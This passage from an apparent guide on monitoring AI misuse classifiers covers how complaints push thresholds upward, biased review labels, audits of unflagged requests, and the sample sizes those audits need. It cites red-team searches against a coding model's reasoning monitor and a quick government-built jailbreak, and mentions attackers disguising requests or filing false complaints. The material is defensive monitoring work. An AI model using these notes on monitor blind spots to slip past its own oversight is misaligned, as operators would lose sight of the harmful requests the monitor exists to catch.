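Labels take time to collect, but an operator can track the scores every day. In the running example, the system flags 10,890 requests a day. A rise to 12,000 would be very unlikely to happen by chance, because random variation is only about 100 requests in either direction. The cause could be an attack, a new customer or a software error that cuts off part of each conversation. The operator has to read some of the newly flagged requests to find out which.

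A stable distribution is much weaker evidence that the threshold is still valid. Suppose attackers find a new way to disguise their requests and recall falls from 90% to 45%. The system now flags 450 malicious requests a day instead of 900, but the total number of flagged requests drops only from 10,890 to 10,440. That 4% drop is no larger than the difference there might be between a Tuesday and a Saturday, so it would be hard to notice on a chart.

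### Why complaints favour a higher threshold

Users complain when a system blocks harmless work, but attackers who get an answer have no reason to report it. Both companies ask for reports of false alarms and use them to adjust their classifiers. When the developer who had been tidying up a user interface complained, OpenAI staff replied, "This will help us tune our classifier", according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*.

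Such reports are useful, but an operator who relies only on them will keep raising the threshold. In the earlier comparison of two thresholds, the higher one caused a tenth as many false alarms but missed 200 more malicious requests a day. If 2% of wrongly flagged users complain, moving to the higher threshold cuts complaints from 200 a day to 20, and the additional misses produce no complaints. At a loss of 99 for each miss, the change makes the system worse, but the support team sees only the 90% drop in complaints.

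Training data can have the same bias if people review only flagged requests. The new labels can teach the next classifier to stop flagging harmless requests, but they include no examples of harmful requests that the old classifier missed. Attackers can also falsely report that a blocked request was harmless, so an operator should respond to a complaint by having someone label the request, and never use the complaint itself as the label.

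Developers can find a monitor's misses by paying people to look for them. In tests of the reasoning monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex, outside testers spent 2,151 hours searching for content that it should have blocked. Experts confirmed 132 of their 279 reports, or about one for every 16 hours of searching. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed only about ten hours to develop a single jailbreak that worked on 78% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI concluded that the monitor needed further hardening. These tests show which kinds of attack succeed but don't measure how often real users attempt them.

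### Auditing requests that passed

To estimate how many harmful requests a deployed system misses, people have to read some of the requests it did not flag. Suppose they pick 3,000 of these at random and find nothing harmful. If a share p of the unflagged requests is harmful, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. The audit therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the harmful share is below about 0.1%.

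The running example has 989,110 unflagged requests a day, and 0.1% of them is almost 1,000. The system catches 900 malicious requests a day, so the audit is compatible with a recall as low as 48%. The example actually has 100 misses a day, or about 1 in 9,900 unflagged requests, so about three out of four such audits would find none.

Sampling more heavily from the higher-scoring unflagged requests finds more misses for the same amount of reviewing. In the four groups used earlier, 60 of the 100 misses were among the 50,000 unflagged requests that scored just below the threshold, and the other 40 were spread across the remaining 939,110.

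| Way of choosing 3,000 requests | From the 50,000 | From the 939,110 | Malicious requests found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 152 | 2,848 | 0.3 |
| Mostly high scores | 2,500 | 500 | 3.0 |

If the sample of 2,500 contains three malicious requests, each represents 20 in that group, so the estimate is 60 a day, with a plausible range of 12 to 175. The operator can also study the three requests and, if they have something in common, lower the threshold or retrain the classifier.

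The drawback is that the operator learns even less about the lowest scores, because only 500 of the audited requests come from that range. A more even split would give a better estimate of the total, but even the best way of dividing 3,000 labels would typically be wrong by about 140, when the true total is 100. The operator can combine audits from several weeks, as long as the traffic and the classifier stay much the same. A random sample of 30,000 requests would contain three malicious ones on average.

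A different kind of classifier can help find misses among the lowest-scoring requests. Suppose a second model rescores the 939,110 requests and places 20 of the 40 hidden misses among its 5,000 most suspicious. Reading 1,000 of those at random would uncover about four misses. This works only if the second model makes different mistakes, so a copy of the first with a new threshold would not help. An operator that stores traffic can also search the previous weeks' requests for a newly discovered jailbreak.

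Labelling errors matter more here than in most tests. If reviewers mislabel one harmless request in 200 as harmful, a random sample of 3,000 will produce about 15 false positives and, on average, 0.3 requests that really are harmful. A second person should therefore check every request that the first marks as harmful, without knowing the first person's verdict.
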